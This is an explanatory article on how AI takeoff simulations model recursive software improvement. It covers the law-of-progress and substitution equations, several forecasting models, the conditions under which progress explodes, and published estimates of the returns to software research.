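# Which assumptions drive results in AI takeoff simulations

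## What a takeoff simulation calculates

An AI takeoff simulation is a computer model of how fast AI would improve once AI systems did much of the research that improves them. "Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from automating part of AI research, or part of the economy, to far exceeding human ability. The exact start and end points differ between models.

The debate over takeoff speed is older than the simulations, and Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) recounts it. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2013 for an explosion in AI ability that could last anywhere from seconds to years. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom was unsure, but thought it plausible that AI could go from human level to superintelligence within days or weeks. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that better software alone could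 sustain an explosion beyond a single factor of ten. A simulation does not settle the dispute, but each side has to put numbers on its view to run one.

### The feedback loop

AI research has two inputs, cognitive labor and compute. Cognitive labor is the thinking done by human researchers or by AI systems in their place. Compute is the processing power that companies use to train AI models, run them and test new ideas. These inputs produce better software, which includes algorithms, training data and techniques for getting more from a trained model.

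*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes two ways that better software yields more AI labor from the same chips. An efficiency gain lets the chips do more work on tasks that AI already performs, much like adding more AI researchers. A capability gain lets AI take over tasks that only people could do before. Either way, the larger AI workforce adds research input, which improves the software further. If better software alone keeps accelerating progress, with compute and the number of human researchers fixed, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

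Two things slow the loop. Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's effort, and ideas get harder to find because each can be found only once. Tadepalli's examples of such ideas are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from, both of which were large, easy gains.

### Two equations

Modelers write the loop down with a law of progress that they take from the economics of growth:

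dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of software, R is the research input, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. The constant δ sets the pace, and modelers choose it so that the simulation starts at the speed they observe today. The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, represents duplicated effort. At λ = 0.8, doubling the research input multiplies the speed by 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

The exponent β stands for ideas getting harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

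growth rate of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

At β = 0.3, each doubling of software lowers the growth rate by about a fifth, unless extra research input makes up the loss. Growth therefore rises with research input R and falls with the software level A. The ratio λ/β, which modelers call r or the returns to software research, compares the strength of these two effects.

The other equation combines labor and compute into the single quantity R. It is the constant-elasticity formula:

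R = [a · L^ρ + (1−a) · K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1−ρ)

L is cognitive labor, K is compute, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck. If K is fixed, R can't rise above a finite level, however much labor is added. When σ is 1 or higher, adding labor can raise R without limit even if K is fixed. At exactly 1, the formula becomes R = L^a · K^(1−a), the Cobb-Douglas form, and each doubling of labor multiplies R by 2^a.

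Forethought's model and Tadepalli's use the same formula with different inputs. In Forethought's, K is the compute on which researchers run experiments. In Tadepalli's, the AI workforce takes the place of K and L includes only humans, so σ describes how well AI work on some research tasks makes up for a shortage of human work on others.

### One time step

This example uses a time step of one month. A, L and K all start at 1, with δ = 0.1, λ = 0.8, β = 0.3, a = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, so ρ = −1. These are round numbers for easy arithmetic, not anyone's estimates.

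In the first month R is 1, and A rises by 0.1 to 1.1. AI does all the research in this example, so labor L grows at the same rate as software and also reaches 1.1. Compute stays at 1. The constant-elasticity formula now gives R = 1/(0.5/1.1 + 0.5/1) = 1.048. Labor grew by 10%, but research input grew by less than 5% because compute did not grow. The law of progress then gives the second month's gain, 0.1 × 1.048^0.8 × 1.1^0.7 = 0.111. Software is now at 1.211, and its growth rate has risen from 10% a month to 10.1%. A simulation repeats these steps for as many months as the modeler wants.

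With σ set to 1 and everything else unchanged, the second month's growth rate is again 10.1%. But by the time software is a hundred times better than at the start, it is growing by 15.8% a month, and that rate is still rising. With σ at 0.5, growth peaks at about 10.3% a month and has fallen to 4.3% by the time software has improved a hundredfold. Two months of data would not be enough to distinguish these versions.

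### Three things to read off the curve

Each run produces a curve showing the level of software or AI ability over time. The curve shows whether an explosion happens, the date a milestone arrives, and how long it takes to get from one milestone to another.

Different outputs of a takeoff simulation depend on different inputs. In the worked example, doubling δ would halve every waiting time, so each milestone would come sooner and the time between milestones would be shorter. It would not affect whether growth eventually accelerates, which depends on σ and the exponents. A claim that some input "drives takeoff" therefore means little unless it specifies the output.

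Since nobody knows the true inputs, most modelers also run a Monte Carlo simulation. They draw the inputs at random from assumed ranges many times, then report the median result or the share of draws with a given outcome.

### Six models

Six models come up repeatedly in work on which assumptions drive the results. All of them contain the law of progress, though their notation differs.

The oldest of these simulations is Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson asked how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. An earlier forecast, Bio Anchors, assumed that hardware and algorithms improve at steady exponential rates. Davidson's model replaced those rates with growth equations and let AI do part of the research before it could do all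 of it, as he explains in a shorter post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*.

Davidson's model calculates the date of full automation and the length of the takeoff. Its main inputs are the compute that would have sufficed to train fully general AI with 2020 algorithms, the distance from 20% to 100% automation, the growth of human investment, and the diminishing returns to hardware and software research. Davidson measures the distance in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, and guesses a factor of 10,000. The feedback loop shortens Davidson's best-guess takeoff from about 12 years with human investment alone to about 5 years once AI automates part of the research and the economy. The Monte Carlo medians were a 3-year takeoff and general AI in 2043. The online *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*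 has slightly different medians, 3.6 years and 2045. Progress has since been faster than the 2023 inputs implied, and the model now matters mostly because the others descend from it.

GATE, from the research organization Epoch AI, puts the loop inside a model of a whole economy. Investment buys compute, compute trains and runs AI, AI automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The model combines a compute-based model of AI development, a framework for automation and a growth model (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025). Users supply the returns to hardware and software research, the ceilings on both, the amount of effective compute that full automation requires, and the cost of expanding chip production quickly. The program itself calculates the path of investment, which, according to Epoch AI's documentation, is the one that best serves a representative household weighing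 consumption now against consumption later. It produces yearly paths for world output, consumption, investment, the share of tasks that AI has automated, and the split of compute between training and running AI, and the date of full automation is one point on those paths.

Davidson and Houlden's Forethought model leaves out the economy and starts later, when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays constant from then on. The user sets four inputs: how much faster software progress becomes at that moment (2 to 32 times, median 8), the returns to software research, the distance to the limits of software, and the penalty for working in parallel. The simulation advances by doublings of software instead of months. After each doubling, it calculates how long the next one will take and lowers the returns slightly,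 so that they reach zero at those limits. The model fixes the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute at 1, so the user can't vary it.

The headline output is the amount of progress made in a set time, whereas the third kind of output is the time taken to make a set amount of progress. Forethought estimated about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in under one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. A "year of progress" includes gains from both compute and software, and Davidson and Houlden attribute half to each. Three years of AI progress from software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software progress at its usual rate.

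The AI Futures Model is the most elaborate of the six. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, released it in December 2025. Unlike the others, it separately models "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and selecting and interpreting experiments. Automated coding drives the first phase of the simulation, and improvements in taste drive the rest. The inputs include forecasts of compute and human labor, how easily labor and experiment compute can substitute for each other, and several guesses about taste. The model outputs dates for a series of milestones, and therefore the time between them. The first milestone is the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI, and the last is superintelligence.

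When first released, the model set the Automated Coder milestone by extrapolating the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two alternatives to the time horizon, the speed-up that AI gives programmers and the revenue of AI companies. It also began to simulate the training runs that must happen before a software improvement takes effect, which slowed takeoff somewhat. By November, AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by an estimated factor of about 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of the model had given this a chance of less than 4%. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps only the simulated runs that match the estimate.

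Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, built a deliberately smaller model related to the AI Futures Model in about 15 hours. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026. Its parameters cover the current pace of software progress, the share of AI research that AI had automated by January 2026, how fast that share rises with effective compute, β, two numbers for the returns to labor and compute, and the future paths of labor and compute. The model assumes that humans work only on the tasks AI cannot do, so if AI handles a share f of the tasks, human labor is 1/(1−f) times as productive, which is 2 times at 50% and 100 times at 99%. The output is a date for 99% automation of AI research, with a median in 2032. Kwa regards this as a forecast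 of when that automation will happen, and leaves the length of the takeoff to models that treat research taste separately.

Tadepalli's October 2026 model calculates whether an explosion occurs, but not its date or duration. Three of its six inputs are growth rates: how fast AI becomes cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance, how fast research staff grows, and how fast the time horizon lengthens. The others are the share of that lengthening due to software, a number for how research work divides between short and long tasks, and σ. From these Tadepalli computes one return for efficiency and one for capability, and an explosion occurs when both exceed 1. That happened in 49% of 200,000 random draws. Tadepalli notes that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the share depends on the input ranges, which are meant to span the published evidence.

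The six models are not fully independent of one another. Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, comes from GATE. Kwa took the parameter ranges from other timelines models and from asking other people, and Davidson contributed to two of the six. Agreement between two of these models may come from a shared assumption, so it is weaker evidence than agreement between separate lines of work.

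## Formulas that say whether progress explodes

The exponents in a takeoff simulation's equations determine whether progress explodes, so you can answer that question without running the simulation. The answer usually comes down to one short inequality, and deriving it shows which assumptions affect the answer and which don't. Dates and durations don't reduce to an inequality like this.

### The basic condition

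Suppose that AI does all the research, the compute that runs it is fixed, and a shortage of compute for experiments never holds it up. The step that turns the law of progress into a feedback loop appears in Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*: the amount of AI labor equals the compute available to run AI multiplied by the efficiency of its software. With compute fixed, software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research, so R is proportional to A. Putting this into the law of progress gives

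dA/dt = k · A^λ · A^(1−β) = k · A^(1+λ−β)

where k combines δ with the fixed compute. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = k · A^(λ−β)

As software improves, its growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls without reaching zero if λ is smaller. Since r is λ/β, progress accelerates exactly when r is above 1. This condition does not depend on the constant k, so the amount of compute and the starting pace do not affect whether progress accelerates.

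The same condition can be expressed in terms of past growth. If software improved at a steady rate over some period, growth in research input must have just made up for ideas getting harder to find. λ times the growth rate of research input then equaled β times the growth rate of software, so r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses this test and finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. Once AI does the research, each doubling of software doubles research input, which produces more than one further doubling of software if r is above 1.

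Full automation of research is therefore not enough to guarantee an explosion. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it may not follow if the difficulty of finding ideas rises fast enough, or if some other input runs short.

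(Anyone comparing papers should watch the notation. Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent 1+λ−β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, that exponent is 1.5 while λ/β is 2. Both numbers pass 1 at the same point, so the test is the same, but the values are not interchangeable.)

### How long each doubling takes

The equation also gives the pace of an explosion relative to its own start. Compare the doubling of A from 1 to 2 with the doubling from 2 to 4. The second covers twice the distance, at speeds that are 2^(1+λ−β) times as high. It therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long, and the same ratio applies to every later doubling. With λ = 1, which means that parallel researchers never duplicate each other's work, β equals 1/r and the ratio becomes

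2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the one before. The ratio is 0.89 at r = 1.2 and 0.63 at r = 3.

If the first doubling of A takes a time D and each later one takes q times as long as the one before, the total time for all the doublings is D · (1 + q + q² + ...). When q is below 1, this sum equals D/(1−q), so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time and the curve of A has a vertical asymptote. When q is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit and there is no asymptote. The table shows the result when the first doubling takes six months.

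| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 148 months | no finite time |
| 1 | 1 | 60 months | no finite time |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 38 months | 55 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 16.1 months | 16.2 months |

The ratio stays above one half however large r is, because doubling the software at most doubles the research input, which at most doubles the speed of progress. Even the most explosive version of this equation therefore takes more than twice as long as its first doubling to reach the asymptote. Ord recounts an early example of this limiting case from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers improving the chips they ran on. If the first doubling of chip speed took two years, the next would take one, the one after that six months, and the series would end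 after four years.

Duplicated effort changes these numbers even when r stays the same. At r = 3 and λ = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last instead of 0.63, and the asymptote moves from 16 months to 29. So two modelers who agree on r and expect progress to explode can still disagree by a factor of almost two about how long the explosion takes.

λ may also not be constant. The standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand of them or a billion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this extrapolation implausible, because research can be split into only so many useful tasks that people or AIs can do at once and then recombine. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, r is 1.33. If λ then falls to 0.5 once the AI workforce is large enough, r falls to 0.83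 and progress stops accelerating. Estimates of r from human research teams can't rule this out, because those teams were far smaller. Epoch AI still expects that automating research would probably produce an explosion.

Not every accelerating curve reaches an asymptote. This one does because the speed of progress is a power of A. Ord's more general test is to add up the time that each small gain in A takes, from the starting level to infinity, and see whether the total is finite. The total is finite if speed is proportional to A^1.01 but infinite if it is proportional to A · log(A), although growth in the second case still outruns every exponential. Ord thinks the second equation could arise if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, perhaps because they learn a little from each other's work. But even slight duplication of effort would push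 growth out of the narrow range where it is faster than exponential but has no asymptote.

### When people still do part of the research

The basic condition applies once AI can do everything, while Tadepalli's condition covers the earlier period when some tasks still need people. Tadepalli's condition has two parts because better software has two effects. Suppose a 1% rise in A increases the research a unit of compute can do on automated tasks by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. Tadepalli holds the human staff and the compute that runs AI fixed.

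Two limits on research input then follow. First, R can never exceed the human staff plus all the AI labor that the compute can supply, which eventually grows in proportion to A^η. The other limit comes from the tasks that only people can do. If AI labor were free and unlimited, research would still have to wait for those tasks. R would then be

L · H^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is the human staff, H is the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli takes to be below 1. At σ = 0.5, halving H makes R four times as large. The same staff now covers half as many tasks, so each gets twice the attention, and research has half as many bottlenecked tasks to wait for, which is worth another factor of two. Since H shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ), this limit grows as A^(μ/(1−σ)).

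R ends up growing at the pace of whichever limit grows more slowly. Putting each into the law of progress gives Tadepalli's two requirements:

efficiency returns: λη/β > 1

capability returns: λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The first is the basic condition with η added, and it reduces to r > 1 when η = 1. The second is new and is the only one that contains σ. With λ = 1, β = 0.5 and μ = 0.3, the capability returns are 0.86 at σ = 0.3 and 1.2 at σ = 0.5, so a modest change in an elasticity that nobody has measured well reverses the answer. In this example, only the efficiency returns matter when σ is 0.5 or higher.

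Fast progress in either efficiency or automation can't make up for slow progress in the other. Suppose efficiency improves very fast but the share of tasks only humans can do shrinks slowly. AI then does an enormous amount of work on the tasks it can handle, but people finish the others at nearly the old pace, so those tasks increasingly limit overall progress. Economists call this the Baumol effect. In a whole economy, it means that slow-growing sectors take up a rising share of costs. Now suppose AI quickly learns new tasks without becoming more efficient. The same chips then supply a fixed amount of AI labor, spread over more tasks, so each task gets less.

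The smaller of the two returns also sets the long-run pace. If it is 0.9, each doubling of cumulative research, adjusted for duplication, multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93, whether the larger return is 1.5 or 50. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, so the case for an explosion depends almost entirely on the efficiency estimate, which is only slightly above the threshold of 1.

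Research never becomes fully automated in this model, because the human-only share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. An explosion can still happen if the share shrinks fast enough. This is an advantage over the basic condition, because people can observe the speed of automation before the process is complete. But the model assumes that η and μ stay constant over an unlimited range of A. It also includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, so neither requirement accounts for a shortage of compute for experiments, which could stop an explosion on its own when labor can't replace compute.

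### Better judgment in place of more researchers

The AI Futures Model has a similar test, but with research taste in place of extra workers. The modelers expect that once AI does all the coding, more coding labor will add little because the company will run out of compute for experiments, but taste can still improve. The test is whether, after that point, improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last, with no extra compute or better coding. They call this a taste-only singularity.

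The condition for accelerating progress has the same form as the basic one, with one parameter replaced. Taste is proportional to effective compute, A, raised to the power m, so each doubling of effective compute brings m doublings of taste. Research input, R, is the quality of the chosen experiments multiplied by their number, which is constant. R is therefore proportional to A^m, and progress accelerates when m is larger than β. The modelers estimated m from two guesses: how much more value a top researcher gets from an experiment than a typical researcher does, and how quickly AI climbs through the human range of skill as effective compute grows.

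They report the result as a ratio, b, which compares the length of each doubling of research speed with the length of the one before:

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

When the group released the model in December 2025, the median values were β = 0.315 and m = 0.248. These give b = 1.2, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last and taste alone does not produce an explosion. But b was below 1 in 38% of simulated runs and below 0.7 in 17%. The group's earlier model, for the scenario *AI 2027*, implied a value of roughly 0.7. Most of the change between the two models came from a less optimistic estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves.

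The size of b depends on what the modeler counts as a doubling. The 20% refers to doublings of research speed. With the same median values, each doubling of software takes only about 5% longer than the last, because software has to double about four times before taste doubles once. Changing the unit can't move the ratio across 1, but it can make the same slowdown look mild or severe. A b from one model can be compared with a doubling-time ratio from another only if both count doublings of the same thing.

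### Several technologies at once

All the conditions so far assume a single loop, in which software improves the researchers who improve software. Cunningham and colleagues give a rule for any number of loops. They draw each variable as a point and each influence as an arrow. Each arrow has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the influenced variable when the other rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Progress accelerates when the strengths of all the loops from software back to software progress add up to more than 1.

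In the basic case, software acts on further progress through two loops. The direct loop has strength 1−β, where β reflects ideas getting harder to find, and the loop through AI labor has strength λ. Progress explodes if 1−β+λ > 1, which is again r > 1. Cunningham and colleagues also turn this rule into a threshold that AI companies could check. They calculate that for progress to explode, each one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents appeared is about 9% per point and rising.

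AI could also improve technologies other than software. It might design better chips, for example, or raise output and so pay for more chips. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) begins with two quantities, technology and capital. Each falls short of explosive growth on its own, but together they grow explosively if the product of their effects on each other exceeds the product of the two shortfalls.

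With values for an economy without AI, the shortfall is 3.4 for technology and 0.6 for capital, so the combined strength of the links must exceed 2.04, the product of these shortfalls, for progress to explode. It is only 0.1, far below that threshold, because people do most of the research and extra capital adds little to it. Automation strengthens the links because AI labor runs on chips, a kind of capital that a growing economy can produce more of.

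The full version follows general technology, software, chip quality, the number of chips, other capital and total output. AI labor is software multiplied by the number of chips and the calculations each chip performs, and AI takes over a fixed share of the tasks in each sector. The condition, with the calibration from April 2025, is

0.5 · f_A + f_Y + f_S + 5 · f_h > 1

Here f_A is the share of general research that AI has automated, f_Y the share of ordinary production, f_S the share of software research and f_h the share of chip research. Each research coefficient comes from that technology's r. Davidson and colleagues put r at 0.83 for a chess program and about 1.3 for other software, and round the software coefficient to 1. General technology has an r of 0.32, but its coefficient is 0.5 because better technology also produces more capital. The 5 for chips comes from the history of Moore's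 law.

Fully automating only software research puts the total at exactly 1, the threshold between explosion and fizzle. Also automating 5% of the tasks in the other three areas raises it to 1.33. An explosion doesn't require fully automating any sector, and automating 14% of the tasks in every sector would be enough. The later paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), simulated full automation of software research with 5% automation in other sectors, and progress reached its asymptote within six years.

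Chip research supplies 0.25 of the extra 0.33 that comes from the other sectors. If the returns to chip research were 1 instead of 5, and software had the chess program's r, the total would be 0.95 and there would be no explosion. So the result depends heavily on whether AI can keep improving chips as productively as human engineers did over the decades of Moore's law.

The 2025 condition also assumes that AI and human labor substitute for each other with an elasticity of exactly 1, so tasks that only people can do never put a hard limit on a sector's output. This leaves out the problem behind Tadepalli's capability requirement. According to the 2026 paper, bottlenecks don't overturn the result if task automation advances quickly enough, which is close to what Tadepalli finds for software alone.

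### What the inequality leaves out

The yes-or-no test for an explosion does not give dates. Forethought's model treats the initial speed-up from automation and the distance to the limits of software as separate inputs from r, and either can matter more than r in practice. Suppose automating research makes software progress eight times as fast overnight, and r is 0.8. The run fails the test because each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last. But the pace takes twelve doublings, a 4,000-fold improvement, to fall back to its level before automation, and those twelve take only as long as 4.6 doublings did before. Most people would call that a takeoff. A run with r = 1.2, no initial speed-up and a ceiling four doublings away passes the test, but it reaches the ceiling only about 15% sooner than it would have at a steady pace.

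Constant exponents also can't describe the changeover from human to AI research. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* measures takeoff by the time from 20% to 100% automation and by the ratio of each doubling time of world output to the next, a measure from the researcher Paul Christiano. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more a fast takeoff and ratios of 2 or less a slow one, and expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 during the transition, then ratios slightly below 2. In the single-loop formula, each doubling takes more than half as long as the previous one, so the ratio stays below 2. A ratio of 3 or 4 requires something else to change during the run, such as a rise in the share of automated tasks.

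The result of the test can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues stress that elasticities may fall as people, data or compute become scarce, so growth that is accelerating now may not keep accelerating. In the first section's worked example with σ = 0.5, growth sped up at first and later slowed. Tadepalli's definition avoids this ambiguity because it depends only on the limit as A goes to infinity, but it puts a long temporary burst in the same category as a failure to take off.

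Growing compute blurs the threshold further. Every condition for a software explosion holds compute fixed, but companies keep adding it. If compute grows at a steady rate and r is below 1, the basic equation settles into steady growth in which software improves r/(1−r) times as fast as compute. Each doubling of compute then comes with one doubling of software at r = 0.5, four at r = 0.8 and nineteen at r = 0.95. Only r = 1.05 passes the strict test, but with compute growing, both 0.95 and 1.05 can mean extremely rapid progress for as long as the equation holds. This helps explain why only 38% of runs in the AI Futures Model had a taste-only singularity, but 43% reached superintelligence within three years of fully automated coding. Compute keeps growing in that model, and better coding also still contributes a little.

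A physical process can't follow the curve to its asymptote, even if intelligence has no limit. Ord's explanation is that each pass through the feedback loop takes time, because someone or something has to design, train and test the next system. If this time, which Ord calls the generation time, can't fall below some minimum, only finitely many passes fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so there is no asymptote, whatever the value of r. Progress could still accelerate for a while as AI shortens the loop. Once the loop reaches its minimum length, growth would settle into a very fast exponential if each pass kept improving the system by the same percentage.

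Ord concludes that we should by default expect growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote, and recommends that AI companies report their generation times. Differential equations like the law of progress leave out generation time. They treat each improvement as taking effect immediately, which is misleading unless doublings take much longer than a training run. In the table's r = 3 case, the sixth doubling takes about 18 days and the tenth takes less than three.

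## Returns to software research

Software progress can keep accelerating on fixed compute only if r, the returns to software research, is above 1. Researchers can't observe r directly, so they estimate it by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by that of research input.

### A worked estimate

Tadepalli estimates that AI software became more efficient at a rate of 0.92 a year, while research staff at leading AI companies grew at 0.86 a year. Both figures are in log points, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Efficiency therefore multiplied by about 2.5 each year and staff by about 2.4. The estimate is

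r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

At that value, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the next doubling.

The 0.86 is the average of two similar counts, one of OpenAI's staff and one of headcount across AI companies. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four rates that differ much more. The last column of the table shows each of these four rates divided by 0.86.

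| Measure of efficiency | Growth per year | Weight | r from this measure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to run a model at a fixed score on a graduate-level science test | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed level of performance | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Compute to reach fixed performance at image classification | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Algorithmic gains that do not depend on the scale of training | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

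Tadepalli gives the first measure half the weight because the cost of running AI determines how much AI labor a fixed stock of chips can supply. But that measure uses only prices for a small set of open-weight models between April 2024 and November 2025, while the other three draw on about a decade of progress. The choice of weights alone can put r on either side of the threshold. With equal weights, r would be 0.92. If Tadepalli had dropped the lowest rate and kept the relative weights of the rest, it would be 1.26.

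### The published estimates

Tadepalli compares this result with earlier ones. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for computer chess in 2024. In 2025, Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated it for language models and computer vision, and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave a range for AI software in general. Later that year, Davidson and Houlden chose a median and range for their Forethought model.

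| Estimate | Kind of software | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Forethought model | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
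| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | none given | 1–4 |

Four of the six ranges include values above and below 1. The language-model range starts just above 1, and Eth and Davidson's starts at exactly 1. Only chess has a central estimate below 1.

The ranges were derived in different ways. The chess range is a conventional confidence interval that Tadepalli calculated from a standard error of 0.15. Tadepalli's own range comes from random draws of the inputs, and r is above 1 in 56% of them. Forethought's range is a judgment by Davidson and Houlden, who set bounds at one third of their median of 1.2 and three times it, then spread the probability evenly between them on a log scale. About 58% of that distribution lies above 1, so Forethought's estimate that software progress will "probably (~60%)" accelerate after the initial speed-up follows directly from the bounds.

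The estimates also share data, so the table's six rows amount to fewer than six independent measurements. Forethought's starting figure, one of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, and one of Tadepalli's four rates all draw on computer vision.

### From 1.4 to 1.2 in five steps

Estimates of r can depend heavily on judgment. For Forethought's median, Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's analysis of computer vision, in which training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers, and then adjust that figure five times.

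Davidson and Houlden first double their estimate of the returns to software research, from 1.4 to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that one doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to about 1.7 doublings of the AI workforce, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. They use a factor of 2. Techniques applied after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, raise the estimate by another 45%, to about 4.

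The remaining steps lower r. Compute for experiments has been growing but would stop growing in this scenario, which takes r down to 3. Larger computers have also let researchers find algorithms that work only at each new scale, and fixed hardware would end that. The correction for this uses two estimates of how long image-classification efficiency takes to double. Epoch AI's is 9 months, and OpenAI's, which holds the level of capability fixed, is 16 months. Multiplying r by 9/16 gives 1.7. The last step subtracts another 0.5 by 2030 because returns are expected to worsen as software approaches its limits, which leaves 1.2.

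The adjustments nearly cancel, so the final estimate is close to the initial one, but other defensible choices give different results. I treated each step as a multiplier and changed one at a time. Leaving out the 45% adjustment for later techniques gives 0.83, which reverses the answer because it is below 1. Valuing a doubling of training efficiency at 1.7 doublings of labor gives 1.02, and valuing it at 2.5 gives 1.5. Leaving out the final step gives 1.7.

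### What counts as better software

The amount of AI labor depends on how much compute a trained model needs to run, but most of the long historical records track how much compute it takes to train one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, quotes three estimates of yearly progress. Epoch AI's implies that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every 8 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed a fourfold gain each year, which is a halving every 6 months. A study of the prices of open models found about a threefold gain, or a halving every seven and a half months. Although these estimates look similar, dividing the natural log of each yearly gain by Tadepalli's 0.86 gives values of r from 1.2 to 1.6. They also measure different things, since Epoch AI's figure is about training and the price study is about running models.

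Raw prices are a poor guide to r, the returns to software research. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Those rates would give an r between 2.6 and 7.9 in the formula. But part of the fall comes from better chips and changes in pricing, and companies can also spend more compute on training to get a model that is cheaper to run. Tadepalli uses only the part of the fall due to better algorithms, about threefold a year.

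#### New abilities

Forethought counts greater capability as extra software, so its chain has two upward steps, without which it would end at 0.4. Tadepalli counts doing a task better as efficiency, assuming that quality and cost are interchangeable within a task, but counts taking on a new task toward the separate capability condition. The 1.2 and the 1.07 are close in value but measure different things, because Forethought's r has to cover everything that better software does, whereas Tadepalli's covers only half of a two-part test.

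#### Better data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with each year's public recipe and each year's public data from 2019 to 2025. Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In small training runs, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 0.63 log points a year. Dividing by 0.86 gives an r of 0.73, or 0.25 for the model changes alone.

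I wouldn't take either as an estimate for a leading company, because the experiment used public methods, small models and ten fairly easy benchmarks. But it does raise a problem for the denominator. If a company gets better data by buying it or using compute to generate it, a count of research staff leaves out part of what produced the gain.

#### Gains that depend on scale

Tadepalli's lowest rate, 0.09, comes from a study that retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training.

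Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains how scale-dependent algorithms affect estimates of r. Suppose a technique improves efficiency 1.1 times in small training runs and 4 times in large ones. A company discovers it, scales up its compute a thousandfold, and then measures a fourfold gain. Most of that gain came from the extra compute, which would not be available during an explosion on fixed hardware, so the resulting estimate of r is too high.

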